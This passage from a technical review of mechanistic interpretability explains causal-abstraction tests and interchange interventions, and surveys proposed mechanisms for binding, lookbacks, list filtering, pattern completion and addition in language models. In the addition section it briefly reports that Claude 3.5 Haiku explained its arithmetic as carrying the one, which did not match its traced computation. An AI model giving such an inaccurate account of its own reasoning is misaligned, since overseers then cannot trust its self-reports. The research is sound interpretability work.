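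Here $x$ is the base, $x'$ is the source, $Z$ is the activation at the chosen location and $n$ is the number of pairs. The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If every source were identical to its base, the intervention would change nothing, and the score would only measure whether the account correctly predicts the network's ordinary outputs.

Suppose the score over many random pairs is 80 per cent. This is far above chance, since neurons that the network ignores would score 6.7 per cent, which is how often two random pairs of digits have the same sum. If the neurons carried $S$ perfectly, the rival account would also score 6.7 per cent at that location.

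But 80 per cent doesn't mean that the account explains 80 per cent of the inputs, or of the network. The neurons might carry $S$ on every input but a little unreliably. Or the account might be exactly right on nine inputs in ten and useless on the rest. A random pair then has a $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81$ per cent chance of containing only inputs on which the account works. Examining the failures can help distinguish these cases, for example if they all involve inputs where $a + b$ is at least 10.

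Even a 100 per cent match can mean little if the location is badly chosen. At the start of the network, one can overwrite the first two digits themselves. Any network that adds correctly will then output the source's first two digits plus the base's third, whichever numbers it adds first. The match supports the hypothesis only if it occurs where the network has already combined $a$ and $b$. One way to check is to look for a part of the activation that changes $a$ without changing $b$. If there is one, the network may just be storing the two digits separately.

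### Learning where the variable is

An account can fail the test because the researcher chose the wrong units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q" using two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ$$

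With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose we align $p$ with the first neuron and $q$ with the second, and choose a base input where only $q$ is true and a source input where both are true. Setting $p$ to its source value should make the output true. But the source's $h_1$ is 0.60 and the base's $h_2$ is 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

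The failure comes from treating each neuron as a variable. Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees recovers the coordinates $p$ and $q$ exactly. If we swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true", as predicted.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by the following steps:

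1. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, $k$. An orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the activation vector, starts out random.
2. The network runs on a base and a source, giving the vectors $h_x$ and $h_{x'}$ at the chosen place.
3. DAS rotates both, takes $k$ coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back:

$$\tilde{h} = R^{\top}\big((1-m)\circ R\,h_x + m \circ R\,h_{x'}\big)$$

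where $m$ is a list with ones for the $k$ swapped coordinates and zeros for the others, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry.

4. The network continues from $\tilde{h}$. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$ to make the account's predicted output more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many pairs, the researcher measures the accuracy on pairs that DAS did not train on.

The size $k$ has to be chosen separately. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the simplest method, which is to train with several values of $k$ and keep the best result.

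In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The account has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. DAS found an alignment with 100 per cent accuracy. They also reached 100 per cent with a language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. The intermediate variable was whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal".

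These two perfect scores had different explanations. In the language model, Geiger and colleagues could divide the subspace that seemed to represent entailment into separate representations of the two words. The subspace stored both words, but the model may not yet have computed how they were related. In the other network, they could not divide the representation of "these two match" into representations of the objects themselves. So a perfect score doesn't show whether a network has computed the variable or only gathered the information needed to compute it.

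### Four accounts of Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned to follow instructions. Earlier work on causal abstraction had been confined to small models fine-tuned for particular tasks. Alpaca's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so repeating the search for every $k$ was impractical. The paper's version of the method, Boundless DAS, learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. The entries of $m$ start between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushes each towards 0 or 1.

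The prompt told Alpaca to answer "yes" only if an item cost between two given amounts, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four accounts, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Account | Intermediate variable | Best accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | At least 0.85 | About 0.50 |
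| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper | At least 0.85 | About 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the limits | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as a unit | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |

All four accounts give the same answers on ordinary prompts, so only interventions can separate them. Suppose the base has limits of 1.30 and 8.55 and a price of 3.50, and the source has limits of 4.00 and 9.00 and a price of 5.00. Both prices are above their lower limits, so swapping the left-boundary variable should leave the answer at "yes". Swapping the bracket should change it to "no", because 3.50 is below the source's lower limit.

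The results favour the boundary accounts, though the other two did not fail completely. On a scale where the random rotation scores 0 and Alpaca's task accuracy scores 1, an accuracy of 0.72 is about 0.48. The two boundary accounts are compatible, since one is a more detailed version of the other.

Wu and colleagues found high scores only at certain combinations of layer and token, and scores near the baseline elsewhere. This suggests that the search can't find a matching rotation just anywhere, even though $R$ contains 16.8 million numbers. They used limits between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range, so the account doesn't explain the model's behavior on prompts where it fails.

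### Approximate and combined accounts

Exact abstraction rarely holds for trained networks, so researchers need a graded version. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction using a measure of similarity between the network's state and the account's state, a probability distribution over the interventions to test, and a statistic that summarises the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is one case, which scores each intervention by whether the two outputs are identical and then averages the scores.

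Other measures can rank networks differently. Suppose two adding networks both score 80 per cent on the hypothesis about $S$, but when they fail, the first network's output differs from the prediction by 1 and the second's by 10. Their average errors are 0.2 and 2. Beckers and colleagues (2019) instead take the largest distance, here 1 and 10. A worst-case measure suits cases where a single bad failure would matter, but the worst case is hard to establish by sampling.

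A researcher can often make an account of a network more accurate by adding exceptions. Suppose a network correctly judges whether pairs match, except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An account that includes this exception fits perfectly, but in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues give reasons why the simpler account might still be better. The simpler account lets a researcher describe the exception as a mistake, in which the network misrepresents the pair, and simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction.

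Sometimes the exceptions follow a pattern. Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose combining several causal models, each of which holds on some of the inputs. Suppose the adding network groups the first two digits when $a + b$ is below 10 and the last two otherwise. The account with $S$ is then exactly right on 55 per cent of inputs. If every pair that includes any of the remaining inputs fails, its accuracy on pairs is only about $0.55^2$, or 30 per cent, and a researcher might reject it without noticing that it holds on more than half of the inputs. A combined account would state when each grouping applies, and the researcher would test each one on pairs of inputs where it should apply.

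Researchers can nearly always raise the accuracy by covering fewer inputs, so they should report accuracy and coverage together. They can also mistake noise for a pattern if they sort inputs by which interventions happened to succeed. The rule for sorting inputs should depend on something recognisable in the input, such as $a + b < 10$, and should work on pairs not used to choose it.

### Causal scrubbing

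Chan and colleagues (2022) introduced a related test, causal scrubbing. An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and checks that the output changes as predicted, whereas causal scrubbing replaces activations in ways that should have no effect if the account is right.

According to the account, the last step for the same base input, (1, 2, 3), uses only $S = 3$ and $c = 3$. The researcher can therefore take the activation for $S$ from (3, 0, 8), whose first two digits also add up to 3, and the activation for $c$ from (7, 1, 3). The researcher replaces everything the account treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs. The output should still be 6. If performance drops, the network was using something the account left out or treated as interchangeable.

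Causal scrubbing is better than an interchange intervention at exposing omissions because it also replaces the activations of neurons that the account ignores. In an interchange intervention, those neurons continue to process the base input normally, so they can be essential to the output without lowering the score. But scrubbing is weaker against vague accounts. If an account allows the output to depend on every detail of the input, no two inputs count as interchangeable, so scrubbing replaces nothing and the account passes automatically. To pass an interchange intervention on $S$, the network has to produce a specific new answer. Geiger and colleagues fit causal scrubbing into the general theory of causal abstraction, together with activation patching and circuit analysis, so a researcher could reasonably use both tests on one account.

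### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until recently, most papers tested their own methods on their own tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods under the same conditions. One part concerns circuits. The other supplies a causal model for each task and scores methods by how well they find that model's variables inside a language model, using only examples the language model gets right.

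In this account, the model answers a multiple-choice question by first computing the position of the right answer and then retrieving the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer in the base is the fourth option, with the letters A to D, and the right answer in the source is the second, with the letters P to S. Replacing the base's position with the source's should produce B, while replacing its answer letter should produce Q. Both differ from the original answer, D, so the output shows which variable the intervention changed.

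The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B in per cent, averaged across layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets. The "selected neurons" method learns which neurons to swap, and "selected features" learns which sparse autoencoder features to swap. The crudest baseline swaps the whole vector.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
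| Answer letter, simple questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Answer position, school science | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carrying the one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The 100 per cent scores for the answer letter are the least informative, because once the model has computed an answer, copying its whole state copies the answer. Answer position is a better test, because the intervention has to change the position without copying the source's letter. In Llama, DAS scored 91 per cent at the best layer, compared with 68 per cent for the whole vector. This is good evidence that Llama represents the position separately from the letter. DAS also found the position in Gemma-2 2B (93 per cent) and Qwen-2.5 0.5B (100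 per cent).

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that DAS has an advantage because it is the only one of these methods that constructs its features using the account's predictions, while the others choose from existing units. More surprisingly, features from sparse autoencoders did worse than plain neurons in every row of the table. A dictionary of readable features may still help a researcher think of an account, but it was a poor way to locate these variables.

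The benchmark also covers the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, whose S-inhibition heads pass on both the position and the identity of the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues predicted the logit difference from these two signals and measured the squared error. The best assignment of whole heads put position in three of the four heads and the name in the fourth, with errors of 2.45 and 2.82. DAS, using directions within the heads, reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. The heads therefore specialise only partly, and the variables do not correspond exactly to components.

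Carrying in addition was the clearest failure. In $17 + 25$, the units add up to 12, so the usual pencil-and-paper method carries a one, while in $30 + 47$ there is nothing to carry. Replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method did better than 44 per cent in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues regard that as chance, and describe Llama's 65 per cent as only a faint sign of success. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that a rotation can't isolate.

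A later competition on the same benchmark makes the second possibility worth taking seriously. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions in training were substantially better at locating causal variables. But Geiger and colleagues, in their work on computational explanation, knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though there are examples in small recurrent networks. Higher scores alone can't settle the question, because a sufficiently flexible alignment map can pass the test on a network that doesn't implement the account.

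### What the test leaves out, and what it can refute

A successful test shows little about how the network computes the variable. In the multiple-choice account, the mechanism for the answer's position is just a lookup table from prompts to positions. The boundary account of Alpaca begins with whether the price is above the lower limit, but doesn't explain how the model compares 3.50 with 1.30 or why it misjudges certain prices.

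A causal abstraction can also omit later steps in a network's computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues hand-build a small network that compares two pairs, using two hidden layers of four units each. A circuit with three equality checks is an exact abstraction of this network. The first hidden layer corresponds to the checks on the two pairs, but the second corresponds to nothing in the circuit, although the network cannot combine the results without it. DAS similarly leaves part of each activation vector unassigned. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of DAS that reserves a subspace for activity with no effect on behaviour.

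The evidence is also limited to the values and inputs that the researcher tried. The small shape-comparison example in *Causal Abstraction* has only 81 possible inputs, so a computer can check all 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate variable. For a language model, the researcher can only test a sample. An interchange intervention also can only set a variable to values that some source input produces, so the test of $S$ doesn't show what the network would do if $S$ were 40.

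The test can refute an account despite these gaps, because it runs the whole network, including the parts the account doesn't describe. If one of those parts interferes with the predicted effect, the output will differ from the account's prediction, whether or not the researcher knows which neuron was responsible. One such mismatch rules out exact abstraction under the chosen alignment, and many count against approximate abstraction.

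A failed test refutes only the combination of the account and its alignment, so a defender can always propose another location or rotation. The "p and q" network shows that this defence is sometimes correct. Wu and colleagues warn that when no alignment turns up, the search may have missed one. A successful test isn't conclusive either, because, as Sun and Toneva point out, alignment with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement it.

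A refutation is therefore most convincing when the same search succeeds for a rival account. With Alpaca, the search found no good alignment for the bracket or the mid-point but did find one for the boundary checks, in the same model and on the same task, so a faulty search is a less likely explanation for the failures. The carrying experiment has no successful rival account. It is evidence against a carry variable that a rotation can isolate at the places Mueller and colleagues searched, but it does not show how either model adds.

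## Mechanisms proposed in large language models

Researchers have also used interchange interventions to test accounts of how language models do things that ordinary text requires, such as keeping track of who has what, continuing a pattern and adding numbers. These accounts differ in how precisely they predict an output and in how much of each the researchers had to fit to the network.

### Keeping track of who has what

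Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asks which city Bob lives in. The model has to connect Bob with Thailand, not France. Researchers call this binding. The connection holds only in this text, so the model must represent it in its activations rather than its weights.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed the following algorithm:

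1. The model gives each pair an abstract label, called a binding ID, which doesn't depend on the names in the pair.
2. It stores the label at the person's name, together with the name.
3. It stores the same label at the country, together with the country.
4. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds the country with Bob's label.

They proposed that the model attaches the label by simple addition. For country $a$ in pair $k$, the activation is

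$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ the label. Averaging over 500 samples gave them an estimate of the difference between the two labels. They added this difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", which should swap the labels and make the model place Bob in Paris. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy on the original answers fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the labels on the people as well should cancel the effect, and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

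Every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families showed the mechanism, and labels often transferred between tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33 per cent, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own labels. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used another method. Their account does not explain how the model creates the labels or looks them up.

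Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) reported in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the activations contain a subspace that mainly encodes order (first, second, third), and that changing the activations within this subspace changes the binding. The binding label therefore seems to be something like an item's number in a list.

### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed how the model uses these numbers. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. The proposed algorithm is:

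1. Mark Bob, the bottle and beer as the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee as the second.
2. At "coffee", store the marks of Carla and the cup beside coffee's own mark.
3. At the end of the question, collect the marks of the character and object in the question. Match them with the marks stored at "coffee", and retrieve "second drink".
4. Use "second drink" to attend to "coffee" again, and copy the word itself.

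Steps 3 and 4 are both lookbacks. In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored beside the content to be retrieved. The other, the pointer, is stored at a later token, where an attention head can match it with the address.

Suppose the source story mentions Carla first and has her fill the cup with tea. If the model uses this algorithm, the last position should contain "first drink" just before step 4. Patching that into the original story should then produce "beer", which is the answer to neither story. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching any layer from 34 to 52 had this effect. Patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs, so the model seems to fetch the word between layers 52 and 56.

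Prakash and colleagues also tested a case where the account predicts no effect. Changing the marks at the characters and objects should not change the answer, because the pointer and the address both change and still match. With the drink tokens held fixed, only the pointer changes, so the answer should switch to the other drink. Both predictions held, which is quite persuasive because an account that only identified where the important information is located would not predict the difference.

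Other stories state whether one character can see the other. For these, the proposed algorithm adds a third lookback, which gives the observing character access to what the observed character did. Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, only patching both worked, as expected if a pointer in one place has to match an address in the other. The experiments do not establish what this lookback retrieves. This gap is important because, without the sentence about visibility, asking what Carla believes is in the cup is nearly the same as asking what she put there. The evidence is therefore stronger for binding than for anything specific to beliefs.

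Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results. Prakash and colleagues chose these models because they do the task well, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 31 per cent of the visibility questions correctly. The Llama 70B model seemed to follow the same steps on BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, but represented the marks in different subspaces.

### What longer lists changed

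A story with two characters has no middle. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that position alone was no longer enough. They proposed two further mechanisms and built pairs of prompts on which all three would give different answers:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Source:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

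They copied the residual stream at the last position from the source run into the original run, just before the model fetches its answer.

| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Answer in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "The group with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism because attention only goes backwards. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can't look for a name with "tea" stored beside it, because it processed "Tim" before "tea". It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea", retrieve that pointer when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to "Tim".

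To test whether the patch carries the word "pie" itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source's answer to "cod", which does not appear in the original. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier layer therefore contains a pointer, which is useless when its target is missing.

With 20 groups, position controlled Gemma-2 2B's answers almost alone at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of them in the middle. Many of the other answers were close to the predicted position, so the model seems to represent a middle position only vaguely. The combined account gives group $i$ the score

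$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve that can be wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms each favour exactly one group.

This account scored 0.95 in Gemma-2 2B on a task about musicians, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. The value of each added term depended on the question, as backward-only attention would suggest. When the question asked for the first item in a group, removing the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term lowered it only to 0.94. When it asked for the last item, the lexical term mattered more.

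The same general pattern appeared in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in two of them it appeared on all ten tasks.

The older account was right about the cases it covered. Both stories in the beer experiment are followed by a question about Carla's cup, so a lexical match would have left the answer at "coffee". The model answered "beer" because position determines the answer when there are only two groups. The mistake was to assume the same for longer lists. The new account keeps position and specifies where it works, but doesn't explain why the model tracks position poorly in the middle of a list. The 0.95 figure applies to averages over 150 interventions at a time, so it does not mean the account predicts 95 per cent of individual answers.

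### Completing abstract patterns

Given "cat pen cat, sun cup sun, fig map", a model should continue with "fig". It can't rely on which words usually go together, because the words are arbitrary. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama3-70B, which solved it 95 per cent of the time after two examples. Their account has three stages:

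1. **Abstraction.** At the third word of each example, heads in early layers find which earlier word it repeats and record its role, such as "same as the first".
2. **Induction.** At the end of the prompt, heads in middle layers look at the roles in the finished examples and predict the next one.
3. **Retrieval.** Heads in later layers find the word with that role in the unfinished example and raise its logit.

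The experiment used a second prompt like "pen cat cat, cup sun sun, map fig" to separate roles from words. The third word in each group repeats the second, so the answer is again "fig". Patching from this prompt into the original should make the model favour "map" if the patch transfers the role "same as the second", but leave it at "fig" if the patch carries only the answer.

Patching moved the logits towards the predicted word at the expected places, which were the third word of each example in early layers and the end of the prompt in middle layers. This shift was an average over 20 prompts, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answer changed.

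Yang and colleagues quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero by removing the highest-scoring heads for any of the three stages. Starting with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all heads to get this effect. This is a rather easy test of the account, since the lowest-scoring heads may do little on any task.

The induction stage relies on heads that mostly differ from ordinary induction heads. Their scores correlate at only 0.13 with the usual induction score, but at 0.82 with the score for heads that carry function vectors. The predicted role may therefore be one example of the task information that function vectors contain. The roles are not fully abstract, because the heads' outputs retain some information about the particular words.

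A model could complete such patterns without following these stages, so good answers alone are weak evidence for the mechanism. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch on a similar task. When the vocabulary was small and there were few rules, the networks first relied on simple word statistics and developed the symbolic mechanism only with further training.

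### Filtering a list

Finding the fruit in a list also requires a model to apply an abstract condition to arbitrary items. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, proposed these steps:

1. Early layers add what the model knows about each item, such as that an apple is a fruit.
2. At the end of the prompt, certain heads form a query that represents the condition "is a fruit", and so attend to the items that match.
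3. Later layers turn the result into the required answer, such as a name or a count.

They tested the second step by taking the heads' queries from a prompt that asks for a fruit and patching them into one that asks for a vehicle from a different list. The model should then choose the fruit in the new list, even though that fruit never appeared in the source prompt.

Patching a single head often had too little effect, partly because other heads compensated. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a procedure on 1,024 examples to select a small set of heads to patch together. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, patching these heads produced the predicted item 86.3 per cent of the time. The same heads, selected only on types of object, also worked for other conditions:

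| Condition | Predicted item chosen |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| A person's profession | 83.6% |
| The country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| A person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhyming with a given word | 4.1% |

The failure on rhymes suggests that these heads compare meanings rather than sounds. Rhyming may depend on other heads, like the one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that seems to match rhyming words.

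The heads also had little effect when the question came before the list. The model can then check each item while reading the list and store a flag at that item, which makes a search at the end less necessary. As with long lists of pairs, a correct account has to include the conditions under which the model uses each mechanism.

### Three accounts of addition

Three papers offer different explanations of how a language model might add 36 and 59, none of which requires the model to carry a one.

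Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that these models represent a number by its size and by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The algorithm is to move both numbers to the last position, add their angles on each circle, and convert the result into logits. On the circle of 10, for instance, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the angle for numbers ending in 5. The model could do this with the identity

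$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

which also features in an account of small networks trained on modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted this representation to the models' activations. Patching in the fitted version of a number reproduced much of the effect of patching in its real activation. However, they could not isolate the step in which the MLP layers combine the angles.

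Nikankin and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to patterns such as "the result is in the nineties" or "the result ends in 5", and each raises the logits of numbers that fit. The model answers 95 because both neurons raise its logit. Disabling the neurons whose patterns applied to a problem reduced accuracy on it more than disabling other neurons did. However, some neurons also promote numbers that don't fit their pattern. One in layer 30 responds to results between 4 and 6 and promotes "5" and "05", but also "948" and "891". Heuristics about the result also leave the hardest part unexplained, which is how the model works out that the result ends in 5 before a neuron can respond to it.

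In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths for addition. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". For example, if the rough estimate lies between 88 and 97, then 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5. Suppressing features along these paths changed the output in ways consistent with their roles. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which didn't match the computation they traced.

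These accounts agree more than their titles suggest. The circle of 10 and Haiku's last-digit path both compute the last digit of the sum. A neuron that reads from that circle would respond to every result ending in 5, so it would look like a heuristic. The choice of models alone can't explain the difference between the trigonometric and heuristic accounts, since both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

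Researchers still disagree about whether the model adds digits using one rule for all of them, a shared rotation, or a separate entry for each pair. If it uses separate entries, an experimenter should be able to disable 6 + 9 without affecting 7 + 8, even though both sums end in 5. This should be much harder if it uses a shared rotation. The features in Haiku look like separate entries, but a method that describes activations with a few active features at a time could also produce such features by cutting a smooth circle into pieces.

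All three accounts are compatible with a mechanism that finds the last digit and the rough size, then combines them. Such a mechanism might also explain why the benchmark tests showed little sign of a carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B, one of the models in the trigonometric study.

### A workspace for concepts the model can report

Some proposed mechanisms are shared across many tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that most brain activity stays within specialised processes, while a small part becomes available to many of them at once. In this theory, a person can describe this part, control it and use it to reason. The proposed counterpart in Claude is a set of representations, in a band of intermediate layers, for concepts that the model can put into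 words.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds these representations using a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Like attribution patching, the lens can therefore miss effects that appear only after a larger change.

Saying that a model has a workspace is a stronger claim than saying that it represents concepts it can report. If a method selects representations by their connection to words, the model's ability to report them is to be expected. A better test would change one concept, say from "spider" to "ant", and check whether the model's report, its reasoning about the number of legs and its later choices all change to match. If only the report changed, the representation would help the model choose words without serving as a shared workspace.

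Outside researchers have started to examine the claim. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. This is a useful check of the method, but far from a replication of the whole finding. *J-Space* also concludes that the work doesn't establish whether Claude has subjective experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts.

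Two of these experts, Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the theory that inspired the work. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic while it was still revising the paper, partly in response to their questions. This probably improved the paper, but it makes their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), less independent than a later replication by another group would be.

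### What researchers fixed in advance and what they fitted

An account is easier to refute if it makes definite predictions before researchers fit anything to the network. For each proposal, the table separates what researchers predicted in advance from what they fitted, as far as the published experiments allow. Researchers may also have revised an algorithm several times before publishing it.

| Account | Set by the hypothesis | Fitted to or read from the network |
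|---|---|---|
| Binding IDs | One label per pair, attached by addition | The label vectors |
| Lookbacks | The steps, and the answer each patch should give | Layers, and in some tests a subspace |
| Mixed retrieval | Three mechanisms with different answers | The layer, the weights and the width of the bell curve |
| Symbolic stages | Three stages and the role of each | Which heads carry them out |
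| Filter heads | Queries that carry the condition | Which heads to patch |
| Addition by trigonometry | Adding angles on circles | The position of the circles in the activations |
| Addition by heuristics | Kinds of number pattern | The pattern assigned to each neuron |
| Addition in Haiku | Little | The two paths and their features |
| Workspace | General properties from neuroscience | The representations and the band of layers |

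Fitting the location of a mechanism is less of a problem than fitting a prediction about it. For the answer lookback, patching the whole residual stream gave the same results as patching a fitted subspace, so the evidence hardly depends on the fitting. The evidence for filter heads does depend on a trained selection, but heads selected for objects also worked for professions, which the training had not included.

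The mixed-retrieval account depends more on fitting. With 20 groups, its formula has 44 adjustable numbers for each type of question: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and three numbers for the width of the curve. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted these to 70 per cent of 8,000 averaged results and kept another 15 per cent for the final test, so the high score isn't just memorisation. But they chose the shape of the formula after seeing how the mechanisms behaved, and the fitted weights describe the mixture but don't explain it.

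A longer list of allowed heuristics would let researchers classify more neurons whether or not the heuristics account was right. Researchers found the paths in Haiku by inspecting the model, so those paths need to be tested on sums that were not used to find them. The general idea of a workspace is compatible with many results, and researchers can test it only once they specify which outputs should change together, and which should not, when they alter a concept.

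## What makes two models' mechanisms the same

Researchers have reported lookbacks and mixed retrieval in more than one family of models. Claims like these need a criterion for when two mechanisms are the same. Researchers use at least five:

- Same components: the same heads or neurons do the work, identified by layer and number.
- Same attention patterns: heads in both models attend to the same places in a text.
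- Same function: a part of each model has the same effect on what comes after it, given the same input.
- Same algorithm: both models compute the same intermediate quantities and use them in the same way.
- Same place in training: the mechanism forms after about the same amount of training.

These criteria can disagree about a single pair of models. Suppose someone swaps heads 3 and 7 in one layer, along with their weights. The layer sums its heads' outputs, and order doesn't affect a sum, so the model computes exactly what it did before, with only the two heads' numbers changed. Requiring identical components is therefore too strict, because it would count the original and the swapped model as different.

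Matching attention patterns are not enough to show that two mechanisms are the same, since the induction heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit have the usual attention pattern but a different function. Mechanisms with the same function can also use different algorithms, as the two versions of induction do when they reach the same prediction through different intermediate quantities. Similar timing is not enough either, because unrelated mechanisms may form at the same point in training.

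### Trott's axes of correspondence

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats the criteria for matching mechanisms as separate axes along which a finding might carry over from one model to another. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections, even though biological networks differ in how they work.

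| Axis | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have heads that continue repeated text |
| Positional | These heads sit about halfway through both models |
| Developmental | They appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | They depend on previous-token heads in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | Their weights lie in a similar region of weight space |

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two mechanisms must match to count as the same. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case, and a disagreement can be informative if it goes with another difference between the models. Induction heads do well on the first four axes, which is one reason they are a promising candidate for a general mechanism.

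Trott tested the positional and developmental axes on heads that attend to the previous token. The models were Pythia language models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. At 16 points in training, Trott ran them on ten English stories and scored each head $h$ by its average attention from a token to the one before:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

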